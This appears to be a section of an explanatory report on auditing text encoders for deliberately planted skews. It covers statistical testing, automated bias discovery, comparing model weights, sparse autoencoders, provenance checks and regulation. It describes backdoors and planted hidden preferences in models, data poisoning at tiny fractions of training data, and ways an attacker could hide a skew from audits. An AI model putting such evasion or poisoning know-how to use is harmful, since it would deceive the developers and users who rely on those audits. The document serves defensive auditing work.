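A developer who doesn't know which subject is skewed has to test many. With 1,000 subjects and a 5% level for each, an encoder with no skew would produce about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the first $z$ value from 1.96 to 4.06, so each subject needs about 2,400 pairs, or 2.4 million in all.

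Testing in two rounds takes fewer pairs, about 1.1 million for the same overall 80% chance of detection. The developer first tests every subject at the ordinary 5% level, then retests only the 50 or so that look suspicious, using new pairs and a stricter level.

Checking the pairs by hand is a bigger obstacle than computing power. A person who spent one minute on each of the 2.4 million pairs would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years. An encoder that handles 100 texts a second would embed the 4.8 million texts in those pairs in about 13 hours. Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma* page advertises retrieval systems that run on everyday devices.

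A language model can write the pairs, but its mistakes may be systematic. If its right-leaning queries are always slightly longer, the test partly measures the effect of length. Adding more pairs would make this spurious difference more statistically significant, not remove it.

Choosing which subjects to test is harder still. Suppose someone has planted a large shift of 0.5 on one company's safety record. A developer who tests exactly that subject needs only about ten pairs. If the developer instead tests workplace safety in general, and 2% of the pairs concern that company, the average shift is 0.01 and the test needs about 19,600 pairs. Knowing which subject to test therefore saves far more work than using a faster computer.

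### Letting a language model choose the subjects

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. They studied seven language models that decided on job applications, loans and university places:

1. An encoder groups the applications by similarity, and a language model reads 30 varied examples and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
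2. For each factor, a language model writes one version of an application that emphasises it and one that removes it. Another check drops any factor whose two versions also differ in other ways.
3. The system tests each factor on a growing number of applications, with a Bonferroni correction, and drops factors that are unlikely to reach significance. Stopping early saves about a third of the work.

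The final tests used 766 to 2,500 applications per factor. They found known biases, such as gender and race, and some that earlier manual studies had not covered, including Spanish fluency and writing formality. In hiring, the effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. A third of the reported biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so some of these findings are less secure than the corrected tests suggest.

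Arcuschin and colleagues kept only biases that the language model rarely gave as a reason for its decision. That step doesn't apply to an encoder, which gives no reasons, but the rest of the method would carry over. A developer could count how often a change moves a document into or out of the top ten, or compare the similarity scores directly. Comparing scores would make better use of the data, because every pair contributes to the average, whereas a test on yes-or-no decisions uses only the pairs where the decision changes.

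An encoder also can't put a bias into words, so its auditors lack a clue that helps auditors of language models. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent tried to identify the biases that researchers had planted in 163 language models. When the agent could only ask questions, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model put its bias into words.

A language model that proposes plausible factors will probably miss a subject that an attacker chose for its obscurity. But a skew can affect an application only through the documents in its index and the queries its users send, so the developer can choose subjects to test from the companies, people, places and disputes that appear in them. This is much easier for a company's technical manuals than for a news search engine.

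### What the weights add

A developer who has the weights can compare a suspect model with the one it came from. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distill to Detect* on language models with planted preferences for owls or Fanta. An automated auditor that didn't know what to look for found the owl preference in 37% of its sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%.

Talaei and colleagues then attached a small component to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The component was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it learned mainly the strongest consistent one, which was the planted preference. The combined model expressed that preference much more openly, and detection rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta. Larger components also learned the preference, but they learned not to express it on unrelated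 subjects. With a different language model, Qwen3 4B, detection rose only to 40% and 47%.

The method needs the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities. An encoder produces neither text nor these probabilities, so a developer can't apply the method to it directly. Talaei and colleagues also leave political framing and demographic stereotypes to future work, because these may involve many scattered changes instead of one strong pattern.

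A simpler comparison could work if somebody retrained the encoder from a known one. The two encoders usually still share coordinates, so the developer can embed the same ordinary texts with both, subtract one vector from the other and look for a direction the differences share. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did something similar inside 33 retrained language models. It averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, and these averages revealed the subject of the retraining. An AI agent with this information was more than 30 times better at identifying the details of the retraining than agents that could only question the models.

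However, the trace mostly disappeared when the retraining data included enough unrelated text. An attacker could add such text deliberately, and a publisher who plants a skew while training an encoder on hundreds of millions of ordinary pairs would include it automatically.

Auditors can also use the weights to choose better queries. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changed the gender signal inside language models and found substantial bias in credit scoring, where a test that swapped explicit gender words had suggested little. A second test, which used male and female names instead of those words, then exposed the bias without access to the weights.

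### Comparing encoders that share no coordinates

Comparison is harder when a developer has no earlier version of the encoder and has to use an unrelated one as the reference model. The two encoders' coordinates don't correspond, and one may produce more numbers per text than the other.

One solution is to rotate one space until it fits the other as closely as possible. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two encoders' vectors for text $i$, this method, called Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises

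$$\sum_i\lVert Ra_i-b_i\rVert^2$$

Suppose one encoder places "nurse" at (1, 0) and "pilot" at (0, 1), and the other places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Every number differs, but a quarter turn makes the two spaces identical, so both encoders relate the words in the same way. In a real comparison, the texts to examine are those that remain furthest apart after the rotation. *Emblaze* (2022) reports that some practitioners aligned spaces this way, though their methods for comparing spaces were often makeshift.

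The other solution is to compare rankings. *embComp* (2019) recommends this because the order of a text's neighbours doesn't depend on the length or scale of the vectors. *Embedding Comparator* (2019) compares each item's nearest neighbours in the two spaces and starts by showing the items whose neighbours are most and least alike. Rankings are also closer to what users of a search engine see. If two encoders return the same top ten for most queries but share only two results on a particular trade dispute, the developer can test that subject further.

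Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, look for whole groups of texts that one encoder puts together and another doesn't. Suppose encoder A groups four sentences by profession and encoder B groups them by object. Each gives a similarity of 1 within its groups and 0 between them. Subtracting B's similarities from A's gives this table:

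| | Nurse, cup | Nurse, car | Pilot, cup | Pilot, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, cup | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Nurse, car | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Pilot, cup | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pilot, car | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The method divides the table by the number of texts and computes its eigenvectors. These are lists of numbers, one for each text, that keep their proportions when multiplied by the table. The eigenvalue is the factor by which this multiplication scales the list. Here, one eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.5. It separates nurses from pilots, the grouping that only A makes. Another, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of −0.5 and separates cups from cars, the grouping that only B makes.

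Jalali and colleagues applied this to 10,000 generated sentences that varied in profession, object, gender and emotion. The groups most specific to the language model RoBERTa reflected profession and gender, while those most specific to CLIP's text encoder reflected objects. Nobody had to specify gender as something to look for, although the sentences had been deliberately generated to vary in gender.

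The method will easily miss a narrow skew, because a group's eigenvalue depends on its size. If ten of 10,000 texts concern one company, and one encoder treats them as identical while the other treats them as unrelated, the eigenvalue is only about 0.0009. Many ordinary differences between encoders would rank above it. The developer could use a collection with more texts about that company, but would first have to decide to investigate the company.

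### Every reference has its own skew

A difference between two encoders doesn't show which one is skewed. Suppose the reference model has a political skew of −0.4 and the suspect model has a skew of −0.1, where negative numbers mean left-leaning. The suspect is 0.3 further right than the reference but closer to neutral. From this difference alone, an auditor couldn't tell whether the publisher had honestly corrected a left-leaning encoder or dishonestly pushed it to the right.

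There is no obviously neutral encoder to compare a suspect one against. All six retrievers in Tang and colleagues' experiment favoured the asker's political side, and the ordinary encoder that Kim and colleagues started with already retrieved more documents about men and more with liberal views. Encoders built on different language models may also start with different values.

Comparing the suspect encoder with ten reference encoders instead of one would show whether it is unusual. But if the ten learned from the same public datasets, they may share a skew, and the unusual encoder could be the fairest. Encoders also disagree widely even when nobody has planted a skew. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much pairs of encoders agreed on which of two statements was closer to a third. On a scale where 1 is perfect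 agreement and 0 is chance, the scores ranged from −0.4 to 0.9.

Rystrøm and colleagues compared 32 encoders with small panels of experts, who arranged policy statements on a surface so that similar ones lay close together. None of the encoders matched the experts as well as the experts matched each other. For example, the experts placed a complaint about central regulation nearer to one about slow changes to Denmark's Budget Law than to one about inequality, while the best encoder did the opposite.

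For the best encoders, agreement with the experts also varied slightly with who had written the statements. The gap was 0.028 between men and women and 0.068 between political parties. The larger gap means the encoder matched the experts on about three more comparisons in a hundred for one party's statements than for another's. It measures how well the encoder represents each party's statements, not whether the encoder ranks one party's statements higher.

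Human judgement is a better reference than another encoder for deciding what a particular application should treat as similar, but it isn't neutral either. Five of the six experts on the Danish panel worked at the same political think tank, and Rystrøm and colleagues warn against treating their judgements as universal.

### Features that people can read

Instead of comparing encoders, a developer can try to label what one encoder's vectors contain. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

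$$x\approx c_1w_1+c_2w_2+\dots+c_Mw_M+b$$

Each $w_j$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant, and nearly all of the weights $c_j$ are zero for any one text. *Latent Terms* (2026) explains that training rewards the network for reproducing the vector accurately with few active directions. As a result, a single direction is more likely than a coordinate of the original vector to correspond to one recognisable concept.

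*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies this technique to dense retrievers. *Xetrieval* (2026) also has a language model write a short description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A developer can then see in words why a query matches a document. In the earlier search for leadership advice, for example, the developer would see that gendered wording had raised the score of the article about a male manager.

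Learning a dictionary from the vectors is a promising way to find subjects that nobody thought to test, because it doesn't start from a list of suspected biases. But the training barely penalizes leaving out a rare skew. Suppose an encoder's vectors have length 1, and a planted skew adds a component of length 0.1 to one in a thousand of them. Leaving it out would increase the average squared error by only 0.001 × 0.1² = 0.00001. The skew could also slightly change the direction of an existing feature, such as the one for a company's name, and the feature's description would stay the same.

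### How the encoder was made

Evidence about an encoder's origin can rule out some kinds of tampering without a search for the skew. The simplest such evidence is a digital signature on the weights, which lets a developer check that the file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. This protects against a third party who republishes a modified copy, but not against a publisher who planted the skew before signing.

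If the training data are published, outsiders can search them for the source of a skew. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a language model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. But a small amount of harmful data is hard to find in a large collection. In an example from *AI Integrity* (2026), an attacker could plant a backdoor in a language model by adding 287 million tokens of poisoned text, or 0.00029% of the training data, even if a filter removed 99.9% of them.

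Kim and colleagues changed an encoder's skew with only 172 training questions for gender and 600 for politics, which they used in a separate final stage of training. A publisher could release a billion ordinary training pairs and leave out the data from a final stage like this one.

If the publisher also releases the code, settings and starting weights, another team can check for that omission by repeating the training and comparing the results. If the published encoder favours one side and the retrained one doesn't, the publisher probably left something out. Small numerical differences between computers can prevent an exact match, so the comparison needs a margin of error, and a skew smaller than that margin could go undetected.

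A successful reproduction shows that the published recipe produces the encoder, but the reproduced encoder would also have any skew that comes from the data. Reading the data may not reveal the cause. Talaei and colleagues planted their preferences by training a model to imitate a biased copy of itself on unrelated subjects, so the preferences never appeared in the training text. To find the source of a skew, a team would have to retrain the encoder without the suspect data or training stage and see whether the skew disappears. Even then, only evidence about the people involved, such as their messages or instructions, could show that they intended the skew.

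### Benchmarks, model cards and the law

Most developers won't retrain an encoder and will rely on what its publisher reports. Public benchmarks have become much broader. *MTEB* (2022) covered eight kinds of task in 112 languages, and its successor *MMTEB* (2025) has more than 500 tasks in over 1,000 languages. But this breadth doesn't necessarily reveal a skew. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that MTEB may be of little use for judging fairness in a particular setting. In their Danish tests, the encoder that best matched the experts ranked only 14th on the benchmark, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.62.

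Publishers still present these scores prominently. The technical report *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) begins with a chart comparing 20 small encoders on MTEB, and the web page for EmbeddingGemma 2 plots the same kind of score against model size. A model card, the document that describes a published model, can also help an auditor. Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* names Gemma 3 as the language model the company built the encoder from, so an auditor knows where to start a comparison. To judge a claim that an encoder has no political skew, a developer would also need to know which subjects the publisher tested, how many pairs it used and how small a shift it could have detected.

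The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested them and to publish a summary of the training content. These duties probably don't apply to most encoders. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can generate language, images or video, and an encoder generates none of these. The duties can still apply to the language model an encoder is built on.

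The Act also regulates high-risk uses, including hiring. The provider of a hiring system has to examine the system's training data for possible biases, and companies that supply components have to give the provider the information it needs. But suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from this second duty unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that builds a hiring tool on a free encoder may therefore have to look for bias without any right to see how the encoder was trained.
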